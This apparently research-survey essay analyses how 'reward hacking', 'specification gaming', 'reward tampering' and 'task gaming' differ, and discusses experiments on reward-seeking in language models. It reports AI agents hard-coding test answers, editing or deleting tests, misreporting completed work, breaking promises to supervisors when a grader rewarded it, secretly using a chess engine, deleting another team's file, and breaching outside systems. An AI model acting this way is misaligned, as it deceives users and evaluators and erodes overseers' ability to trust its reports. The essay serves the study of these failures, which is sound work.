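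Causes can differ even between two ways of influencing people. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that recommends political content and earns reward when users engage with it. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise its simulated users early on, because polarised users responded more reliably to later recommendations. This resembles case 4, but only the users change, while the reward function keeps counting engagement in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that existing remedies for reward tampering are not enough to prevent this behaviour. For instance, having an agent judge its plans by its current reward function would not help, because polarised users click more, and that function rewards clicks too.

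Warning signs differ too. An attempt to edit a score file can show up in a log of file access, while flattery raises the ratings a company might use to check its model. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update partly because users in small-scale tests liked it. Tests designed for sycophancy can also miss related behaviour. The manipulative chatbots Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than the original model on standard sycophancy tests. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to target them, but its test scores did not change.

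In reply to the commenter who saw a single cure for all Goodhart problems, someone suggested that different failures might need different mitigations. Skalse and colleagues do offer general advice, to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. For a score file, that can mean changing a permission, but for flattery it requires a reliable way to recognise flattery. Williams and colleagues tried something similar by using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

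## The case for sorting by what the model is trying to do

The narrow and broad approaches both classify what a model did. Some researchers object that this leaves out why the model did it.

Suppose two summarisers write identical padded summaries, and the same reward model gives both a 7. One pads out of habit, because training has made long summaries more probable. The other pads strategically, because it has worked out that the reward model favours length. Neither has altered the reward process, so both earlier approaches treat them alike. If both then learn that the company has switched to a reward model that favours brevity, the strategic summariser will start writing short summaries at once, while the habitual one will keep padding until further training changes the habit.

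### Exploiting a reward and cheating on a task

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two phenomena that share the name. In misspecified-reward exploitation, reinforcement learning strengthens a strategy that earns a high reward but that the developers would rather not have rewarded. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described in its prompt.

To identify misspecified-reward exploitation, a researcher needs to know what the model does, which reward function it was trained on, and what the developers wanted that function to reward. A researcher can identify task gaming without knowing anything about the reward function, because the behaviour counts as task gaming whatever caused it. For example, METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts,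 the model rewrote the script to copy an existing model and add random noise to it, so that it looked as if fine-tuning had taken place.

Exploiting a misspecified reward and cheating on a task can each occur without the other. Meta's chatbot, which learned to say goodbye too often because farewells tended to earn hearts, exploited a misspecified reward but did not cheat on anything a user had asked for. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites an experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking made it game tasks more, though no reward function had favoured the cheating. It also mentions the speculation that leading models cheat because well-designed training taught them persistence, which carried over into cheating when honest attempts failed.

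In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used a misspecified training reward that taught a model to game tasks stated in its prompt. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks where cheating could earn a high reward. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the share of attempts in which the model cheated rose from 3% to 38%.

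Repairing the training environment may not be enough if the cheating has another source. For that case, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests making models less intent on appearing successful and more willing to admit failure. Reward exploitation and task gaming also carry different risks. Many exploited rewards are harmless, such as one that makes a model overuse the word "genuinely", but others can teach deception. Task gaming is mostly a nuisance now, but it could do particular damage in safety research, where success may be easier to fake. For example, a model could report that a change improved another model's safety scores without mentioning that the other model had also become better at recognising safety tests.

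Calling both phenomena "reward hacking" can make one look like proof of the other. METR uses the term for any cheating on its tasks, but notes that models receive no reward for their scores on them. It infers that the models learned to cheat for reward in training and continue to cheat on its tasks. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes this as plausible but unproven, because METR's results could also have other causes.

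### Cheating against explicit instructions

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks neither "reward hacking" nor "specification gaming" is a good name for task gaming. The boat in CoastRunners earned a high reward by circling, but Byrnes asks what objective OpenAI's o3 is scoring highly on when it deletes a failing test for a user who asked it to debug some code. The user didn't want the test deleted, and deleting a test is not debugging, even on a very literal reading of the request. If the user had also written "Don't cheat", a model that cheated would be doing the opposite of what its specification required.

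Byrnes suggested plainer names, such as "lying and cheating" or "loophole-finding", and a longer one that describes the behaviour as generalising from a training process that rewarded cheating. The longer name includes a hypothesis about the cause. Byrnes thought people should state that hypothesis openly, because it might be false, rather than hint at it with the word "reward".

In reply, another commenter argued that the score is the specification when a model is taking a test. He imagined building a training environment for a friend, where a model earns a high score through behaviour he didn't want. He thought it would be strange if he couldn't call this specification gaming until the friend told him whether the score had been used in training.

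This is a good answer for formal tests, but it doesn't cover ordinary use, where nobody calculates a score. The commenter was hesitant to use the term there and agreed that it doesn't fit a model that edits tests without fooling the user. "Task gaming" fits Byrnes's example better, because it refers only to the task in the prompt.

Models can also learn to cheat despite a rule against it. Before the coding training, Khursheed and colleagues taught some copies of their model a set of written rules, including never to game an evaluation. Those copies still learned to cheat on the coding tasks. They cheated less than the ordinary model only on a set of short written tasks that looked quite unlike the training.

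### Turner's reward optimisers

The AI researcher Alex Turner instead sorts cases by motive. He argues that Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition of reward hacking combined specification gaming with what he calls reward optimisation. A model games a specification when, for example, it writes the expected answers to software tests into its code instead of writing a working program. A reward optimiser tries to increase the numerical reward for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number, which is reward tampering. It might also leave the function alone and search for whatever input its particular reward model scores highest.

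Reward and task success usually go together in training, so Turner defines a reward optimiser by which one it chooses when it can't have both. Such an agent reliably prefers "reward but no task completion" to "task completion but no reward". In his example, an agent that normally earns reward for eating pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward. The definition doesn't require the agent to have an internal representation of reward.

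Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning would not produce systems that mainly value their reward, a claim that some readers later took to be about specification gaming. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, for three reasons:

- Language models read many descriptions of clever AI systems that are always trying to get reward. A model that regards itself as a clever AI system may imitate them.
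- It has proved easier than he expected to give a language model a chosen priority. Someone who wanted a model to prioritise reward could simply tell it to, or train it to.
- Language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. Turner had argued that a system would settle on other goals before it could learn about reward, much as people come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. That argument fails if a model can think about reward from the first day of training, because the training can then reinforce those thoughts.

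He still predicts that nobody will train a system with reinforcement learning and find that it has spontaneously become a reward optimiser. To make this testable, he wrote two predictions with conditions for deciding them. The first would turn out wrong if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication showed a system that met all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it picks more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward. It does so more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
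- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody had told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task is not enough.

The second prediction is about whether reinforcement learning alone could be responsible. It would fail only if the first prediction had failed and there was also evidence that the model wasn't acting out a stereotype. That evidence could come from repeating the result with a model that had never read about AI, reliably removing the stereotype and finding that the behaviour persisted, or credibly tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

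Turner counts a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic as evidence for his view. He says Anthropic gradually nudged a model towards modifying its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner acknowledges that motives are hard to test, since different ones can lead to the same action. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase it has read. Or it may be pursuing reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

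### A test based on changing beliefs

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, tried to get round this problem in a study published in July 2026. The study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in everyday use.

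Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model that has learned to skip every difficult test by adding the same line of code may never represent a grader. A reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. This also makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker does the same thing as a model that cares about the developers' wishes.

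Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match, as in the example of the two padding summarisers. They avoided relying on the prompt to change the belief, because a model may not believe what it reads there. When they tried stating a conflict between the grader and the user in GPT-5.5's prompt, the model treated it as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

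Instead, they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if a claim were true. One claim was that OpenAI's automatic graders favor list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over loops. The documents described what the graders favor but gave no examples of AI systems writing code to match, so the models could not have copied that behavior from the documents.

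Changing a single belief turned out to be a misleading test of what a model is trying to do. A model that learns that graders like list comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the user. In an early trial, the researchers taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that a fictional EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and started using list comprehensions.

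The researchers therefore made the beliefs conflict. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives the resulting measure as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f),

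where *f* is a feature such as list comprehensions, ¬*f* is its opposite, G is the grader and D is the rival whose preferences conflict with the grader's. Each rate is the share of answers that contain *f*. If a model uses list comprehensions in 70% of its answers when it believes the grader prefers them, and in 40% when it believes the grader prefers loops, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap.

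For many results, Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in log-odds instead, because a feature that already appears in nearly every answer has little room to become more common. Rises from 50% to 60% and from 89% to 99% are both ten percentage points, but in log-odds they are about 0.4 and 2.5.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve o3's capabilities. The checkpoints had not had any safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested three choices of coding style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop on them. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a comparison that should matter little to a coding model, the fictional EU law. They fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint,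 one for each combination of six authority pairings, three styles and two directions for each conflict. They then compared the code these versions wrote in 14 coding tests.

Averaged over the tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed much less. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints responded more to everything in the documents.

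The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises. On a test that combined coding with moral dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. For the average of all 14 tests, the researchers put the probability of an increase at 1.000 for each pairing with the grader. That figure accounts for chance variation in the sampled answers but not for differences between fine-tuning runs or between training runs. All four checkpoints come from a single training run of one model.

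The late checkpoint also recalled the invented documents more often in its written reasoning, which could have made the gap look larger. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew. This check is limited, because on the ten tests added for this experiment it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The gap also grew when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds.

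In March 2026, OpenAI had reported a related change in the same training run. The model's written reasoning increasingly included discussion of how its work would be graded or monitored, even in tests where the total amount of reasoning hardly changed. The rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in training stayed very low, so a count of successful exploits would have missed the change. This is probably the best empirical support for looking at motives, but a model can reason about what a grader rewards and then not act on it.

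### When honesty depends on the grader

Coding style is a trivial matter, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one scenario, an agent can't finish a coding task without a restricted editing tool, and it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

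| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks did not make it more dishonest. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect this is because all the documents discussed honesty and promises, which may have made the models more honest in general. That could explain why the early checkpoint's rate fell in both conditions, but not the difference between the conditions.

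A second scenario pressured the models to falsify reports to a regulator. Again, the early checkpoint's behaviour depended only slightly on what it believed about the grader, while the late checkpoint's depended heavily on it. These results show that a model can look honest in a test because it believes that honesty is being graded, and the same model might be dishonest where it expects a different grader or none. They don't show how far the effect of these beliefs extends, because the two scenarios are similar to each other and to the situations in the documents.

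### Checking the measure on models with known habits

Nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking o3 is, so Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each copy sided with the authority it had been trained to please. On the three other coding tests, the copy trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly on average. However, the original model had favoured the grader more, and the training moved it towards users on all four tests. The method therefore detected the direction of the change, but a gap in the grader's favour may partly reflect a model's starting tendency.

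A stronger check used two models that the researchers hadn't trained themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks in which they learned to pass by altering the tests. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

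The invented documents didn't mention altered tests, so a habit of editing test files wouldn't by itself explain why the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b became so sensitive to a grader's preferences about lists. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating seems to have made the model more attentive to graders in general. Kimi K2.5 changed less, which fits the impression of Redwood's researchers that it had absorbed the training less deeply. The evidence that the gap measures a general tendency is encouraging but limited, since it comes from only two models and Kimi K2.5's results were inconsistent on one of the other tests.

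### What a large grader gap leaves open

A large grader gap shows that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, but not why. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which value the grader's approval as an end in itself, from instrumental ones, which seek approval to protect some other goal. An instrumental reward-seeker might want to avoid being retrained or to gain influence later. Both kinds would switch from loops to list comprehensions if they learned that the grader prefers comprehensions, so both would have a large gap.

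Instrumental and terminal reward-seekers could behave very differently once the grader lost its power over them. An instrumental one would have no further reason to seek its approval, while a terminal one might continue to. The study didn't test this. The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, since OpenAI had warned in March that reasoning about graders may be hard to classify as terminal or instrumental.

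The gap doesn't measure tampering. Choosing a style of quotation mark doesn't change the reward process. Breaking a promise deceives the supervisor in the scenario, but it doesn't change the grader, its inputs or the score. The o3 checkpoints sometimes searched for a grading script and read it, and did so in up to a third of runs on the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Reading a script can help a model exploit it, but doesn't alter anything. The researchers suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process, but this is a prediction, not one of their results.

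The study comes closest to meeting Turner's condition about the origin of the behaviour. Sensitivity to the grader grew during ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers did then fine-tune the checkpoints on documents, but these contained no instructions to maximise reward and no demonstrations of how to do it.

Turner's condition about choosing reward over the task is harder to apply. In the coding tests, a model could finish the task in either style, so it didn't have to choose between the task and the reward. When the late checkpoint broke its promise, it both finished the task and pleased the grader. It made a choice more like the one Turner describes when it held the opposite belief, that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. It then did not break its promise 91% of the time, even though this usually meant leaving the task undone. But a model that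 simply valued honesty would have done the same, and Turner requires diverse tasks, while these two scenarios were similar.

In a cleaner example, a user asks for a random odd number, while what looks like a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even numbers. In one run, a late checkpoint noticed the block and answered 4. It gave up the task for a reward, as Turner's reward optimiser would, but Højmark and colleagues say they picked this transcript as an illustration. The checkpoint also did nothing to the reward signal itself. The study therefore doesn't meet Turner's remaining condition, and his first prediction stands. His second prediction also stands, because it can fail only if the first does.

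The definitions differ too. Højmark and colleagues count a model as a reward-seeker only if it represents its grader, which Turner doesn't require of a reward optimiser. Turner does require the model to prefer reward over the task itself, but a model can be strongly reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense without ever having to choose between the two.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* reserves "reward seeker" for a model that cares about reward in itself, a stricter definition than Højmark and colleagues use, and reports no known examples. The o3 results don't contradict this, because they can't separate terminal from instrumental motives. If such a model did exist, task gaming would be harder to distinguish from exploiting a misspecified reward, because the model would treat high reward as its task and might flatter a rater to cheat deliberately at that task. The post argues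 against merging the two categories in advance, since this would build an unproven claim about motives into the vocabulary.

### Whether the motive changes what developers should do

Access controls work regardless of the model's goals, and engineers can check a file's permissions much more easily than they can determine those goals. This favours the narrow approach for at least some decisions.

Motives matter more when developers choose how to train a model. Developers usually fix an exploited measure by adding training examples in which the measure and the real goal conflict. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in the new examples will score just as well as one that shares the developers' aims, so training will not favour either. The model may learn only that graders now check for honesty in those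 situations. Developers who looked only at its behaviour would conclude that the fix had worked.

In a discussion of Turner's argument, one reader doubted that it matters whether a model wants reward for its own sake. He thought a model that games specifications was nearly as dangerous, except in the rare case where a model can overwrite the stored reward number. He added that a model in everyday use would usually have no reward signal to overwrite. Another reader replied that developers who expected a true reward optimiser should put much more effort into securing the reward process. He also thought that the first AI systems as capable as people might keep learning while in use, and so still have a reward signal.

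## Agents that can reach their own graders

In Everitt and colleagues' gridworld, the agent could tamper because the researchers had put the reward settings on squares it could visit. Coding agents often work in a similar setup, though nobody planned it. An agent gets a copy of a software project, edits files and runs commands. When it finishes, a program runs the project's tests and records which ones pass. The tests are often in the same folders as the code the agent is supposed to fix, so the agent may be able to change them.

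In training, the test result becomes the reward and changes the model's parameters. In an evaluation, researchers report the result as a score, and the parameters don't change. In ordinary use, it only shows whether the code works. Editing a test therefore interferes with a reward process in training, but not necessarily anywhere else.

"Reward tampering" now literally describes some things coding agents do in training. But most of the published cases come from evaluations, where the score wasn't used to train the model, and no model in the cases below overwrote a stored training reward.

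### What the models altered

A model can cheat by hard-coding answers without tampering with the grader. In late 2025 CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. One benchmark it had used, SWE-bench Verified, asks agents to fix real faults in open-source software. OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests on 5 of 498 tasks with code that clearly wouldn't have worked as a real fix. It had either added special handling for the tested cases or removed a check from the program it was repairing.

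CAISI also found five models editing the tests themselves, for example by changing the expected output or skipping a test that failed. Each model did this on only one or two tasks. The edits had no effect on the score, because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

A model can also change something the test relies on without editing the test file. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites an example from Anthropic in which a model altered the comparison between its program's output and the correct answer so that it reported a match whatever the output was. An agent asked to speed up a program could similarly alter a timer so that slow code appeared fast. In both cases, the test applies the intended rule to a false reading, much as Armstrong's AI gets a high reading from a barometer under a small dome.

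The same post mentions a model that knows an AI judge will grade its answer and adds a remark to the answer saying it deserves a high score. The remark doesn't change the judge's instructions or the stored score. It is still an odd case, because a language-model judge reads its instructions and the answer as one stretch of text, so the remark can work like an extra instruction.

Agents sometimes alter tests that aren't part of any grader. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format deleted a failing test that it hadn't managed to convert, then told the user that the conversion was complete. Severe cases of misreporting success occurred in about 2% of sessions.

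### One case, three classifications

The table applies the three views to these cases. In the third column, "gaming" means specification gaming, and the narrow terms are extended to cover evaluation scores as well as rewards.

| Case | What the altered part produced | Narrow terms | One broad category | What the model is trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini writes code that only suits the tests | Nothing altered in the grader; the tests gave an evaluation score | Gaming | Reward hacking | Task gaming, motive unclear |
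| Models edit tests that the scoring system restores | Nothing; the original tests gave the evaluation score | Attempted tampering | Not reward hacking, since the score didn't rise | Task gaming, as if the edit had worked |
| A model alters a comparison during training | A training reward | Reward tampering | Reward hacking | Task gaming that also exploits a misspecified reward |
| A model tells an AI judge to score it highly | A training reward or an evaluation score, depending on the judge's use | Gaming, unless the developers relied on answers containing no such appeals | Reward hacking, if the score rises | Task gaming, probably with a grader in mind |
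| An agent deletes a user's test and hides it | Neither | No reward process to tamper with | Reward hacking only if the user's approval counts as the proxy | Task gaming |

The views differ most over the restored tests. Someone who uses the narrow terms would say that the models tried to interfere with the grader and that an access control stopped them. Skalse and colleagues' inequalities compare the rewards that policies actually earn, and the edits earned nothing. For someone interested in motives, a failed attempt is about as informative as a successful one. The choice of view greatly affects any count of cases, because CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes.

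Even a successful edit could come from habit or strategy. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* calls the first a reward-instilled reflex and the second flexible reward-pursuit.

### When the altered part sets the training reward

According to *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, papers from Anthropic and OpenAI describe training in which the reward strongly reinforced cheating on coding tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, quotes some of the reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training. One model considered making a verification step always report success.

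The older vocabulary fits these cases best. A test suite whose result becomes the reward is a reward function in Everitt and colleagues' sense. A model that changes how the suite checks for matches is tampering if the developers relied on that check to report real matches. Wireheading in the narrow sense would require the model to change the result after the tests had produced it. In the Anthropic study that Turner cites, a model very occasionally modified its own reward function after some nudging, which comes closer to narrow wireheading.

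A model that can exploit its grader may not learn to do so. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with a checker that is vulnerable to it. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the flawed checkers' scores, and used one secure checker to see how much of the reward was undeserved. The models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

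The undeserved part of the reward grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. But many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a correct program, with bugs that the flawed checker had missed. This is a practical problem for definitions that only compare observed reward with true reward, because an unnoticed bug and a deliberate exploit can produce the same gap between the two.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b each succeeded in about 35% of cases. When it didn't, gpt-oss-20b still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. Both models faced the same checkers and were about equally able to exploit them, so a list of the checkers' weaknesses would not have predicted the difference in how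 often they did so without being asked.

### Scores that trained nothing

METR's June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, measured cheating on evaluation tasks. Rogero reproduces its table of cheating rates under five versions of a prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
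| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows may be partly due to chance, but the cheating rate was at least 70% in every version. That makes it hard to explain the cheating as a misunderstanding of what the designers wanted.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids the word "reward". Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut or workaround that is out of scope for the task or against its rules, and does not use the term to imply an intention to deceive. AISI gave models hacking exercises with a fixed scope, and every model it analysed tried to cheat in some of them. More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more often.

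One of AISI's exercises was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Everitt and Hutter had imagined a similar case in 2018, in which an automated administrator finds its own reward in a computer's memory, but AISI's model had no training reward to gain.

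Some recent papers keep the term "reward hacking" but define it as passing checks in unintended ways. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating the task's intent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines it as cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Neither definition requires that the check was used to train the model.

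Vaid's experiments also show that this kind of cheating can increase without any new training reward. The 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a new problem and a blank record. Of those whose earlier record had contained an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been blank.

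Reading alone produced these large effects. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A developer who fixed every reward function used in training would still have to decide which parts of each other's work agents may see.

### A chess engine and "your own ability"

Some agents get a high score with good work that is not their own. Rogero reports that Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. An employer might welcome an existing fix, but the benchmark is meant to test whether the model can work out the solution itself. Whether the model cheated depends on that condition, which the designers may not have written down.

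In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (November 2026), Hoang tested how much such a condition matters by repeating an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played a game of chess against a strong program. The prompt told the model that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. It did not mention that a chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed using it in its final output.

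Hoang then added a link to a short definition of "your own ability" as performing the task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't forbid the engine. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, but the change is too large to be a fluke. Even if the definition had halved the rate of engine use, there would be only about a 3% chance of seeing none in five games.

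He then tried 41 shorter wordings and ran ten new games with each of the five most promising. Just replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Three of the other wordings reduced it to zero, and a linked file that said only "Your own knowledge" left it at three in ten.

Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one. A model trained to use tools could reasonably count the tools on its computer as part of its ability. His results weaken but don't refute the claim that Astra knew it was breaking a rule. Astra may have understood the rule from the start and followed it only once it was stated. It didn't mention the engine, which fits that reading, though it wasn't asked how it had chosen its moves.

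In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the definition stated a condition under which winning was supposed to reflect skill. Using the engine was not tampering with the grader, because the engine did not change the rules, the opponent or the recorded result. It would clearly have been task gaming with the definition in place, but without the definition, it is open to dispute whether the same moves and score count as task gaming.

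A reader of Hoang's post objected that a user can't try dozens of wordings and keep the one that works. To rely on a model, people need to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. That is a good reason to worry about the behaviour whatever we call it, but it doesn't settle whether Astra cheated.

Ambiguity probably explains some results better than others. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, an earlier chess study, found that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often cheated by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* adapted tasks from METR and from the organisation behind that chess study. It found that models' behaviour was quite sensitive to wording, but OpenAI's o3 often cheated even when the instructions told it not to, which Hoang's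 explanation doesn't cover.

### What Gray Swan's cheating rates count

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for leading models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's "Reward Hacking" benchmark gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results.

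| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, but small differences are less reliable. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its margin of error as 1.2% to 7.8%.

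According to Faisal, the benchmark counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. Tampering with the scorer is close to reward tampering, except that the score belongs to an evaluation. Undermining the goal is task gaming. Crossing a boundary may not involve a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

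A single rate doesn't show how often a model did each of these things. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% would be the same whether all of its cheating involved tampering with the scorer or none did. The rates also don't measure what a model's training rewarded or whether the model was thinking about a grader. They exclude flattery, because Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for sycophancy. In that respect, Gray Swan's "reward hacking" is narrower than the term as used in the surveys of language-model research, although it also includes boundary-crossing.

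Reward Hacking in the Wild, a public collection of complaints about AI agents, uses "reward hacking" both as a name for the whole collection and as a label for one category of complaint. The site's front page, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, counts 3,607 reports from users. An automatic classifier labelled only 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering. Because people choose what to complain about, these figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave.

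### Which term fits the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Rogero lists the attack as reward hacking because the models were apparently trying to cheat on a test. If that was their aim, "task gaming" is the best term for it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for an evaluation, so the test score may not have been a training reward.

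Calling the incident "reward tampering" would require evidence that the models interfered with the process that produced their training reward, and calling it "wireheading" would require evidence that they set the reward themselves. Looking for a test's answers on another company's computers fits neither term. Rogero also argues that OpenAI's earlier training had reinforced this kind of exploit-seeking. If so, a misspecified reward may help explain the models' behavior, but the term for that cause would still not describe the break-in, which was a security breach for Hugging Face regardless of what the models were trying to score.

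## Risk arguments that turned on the loose terms

Mislabeling the Hugging Face break-in does little harm to people who know what happened, but it can do more harm when the label is used to argue about what AI systems will do next. "Reward hacking" can mean cheating on a task, exploiting a faulty training reward or pursuing reward for its own sake, so an argument can start with evidence of one and conclude something about another. Four inferences are open to this mistake, though some are easier to find in print than others.

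### From cheating to seizing the reward

In an essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner reports a question he gets from people who have seen language models reward-hack: "Does that mean that reward is the optimization target?" They think the cheating refutes his 2022 claim that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward. Extended to a prediction about risk, their reasoning looks like this:

1. Language models reward-hack.
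2. A system that reward-hacks wants reward.
3. A system that wants reward will seize its source when it can.
4. Therefore, language models will seize the source of their reward when they can.

"Reward-hack" changes meaning between the first two steps of the argument. The evidence for the first step is that models find unintended ways to pass, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. The second step holds only for what Turner calls reward optimisation, where a system tries to increase reward for its own sake. A model can hard-code answers without optimising for reward, either out of habit or to make the tests pass.

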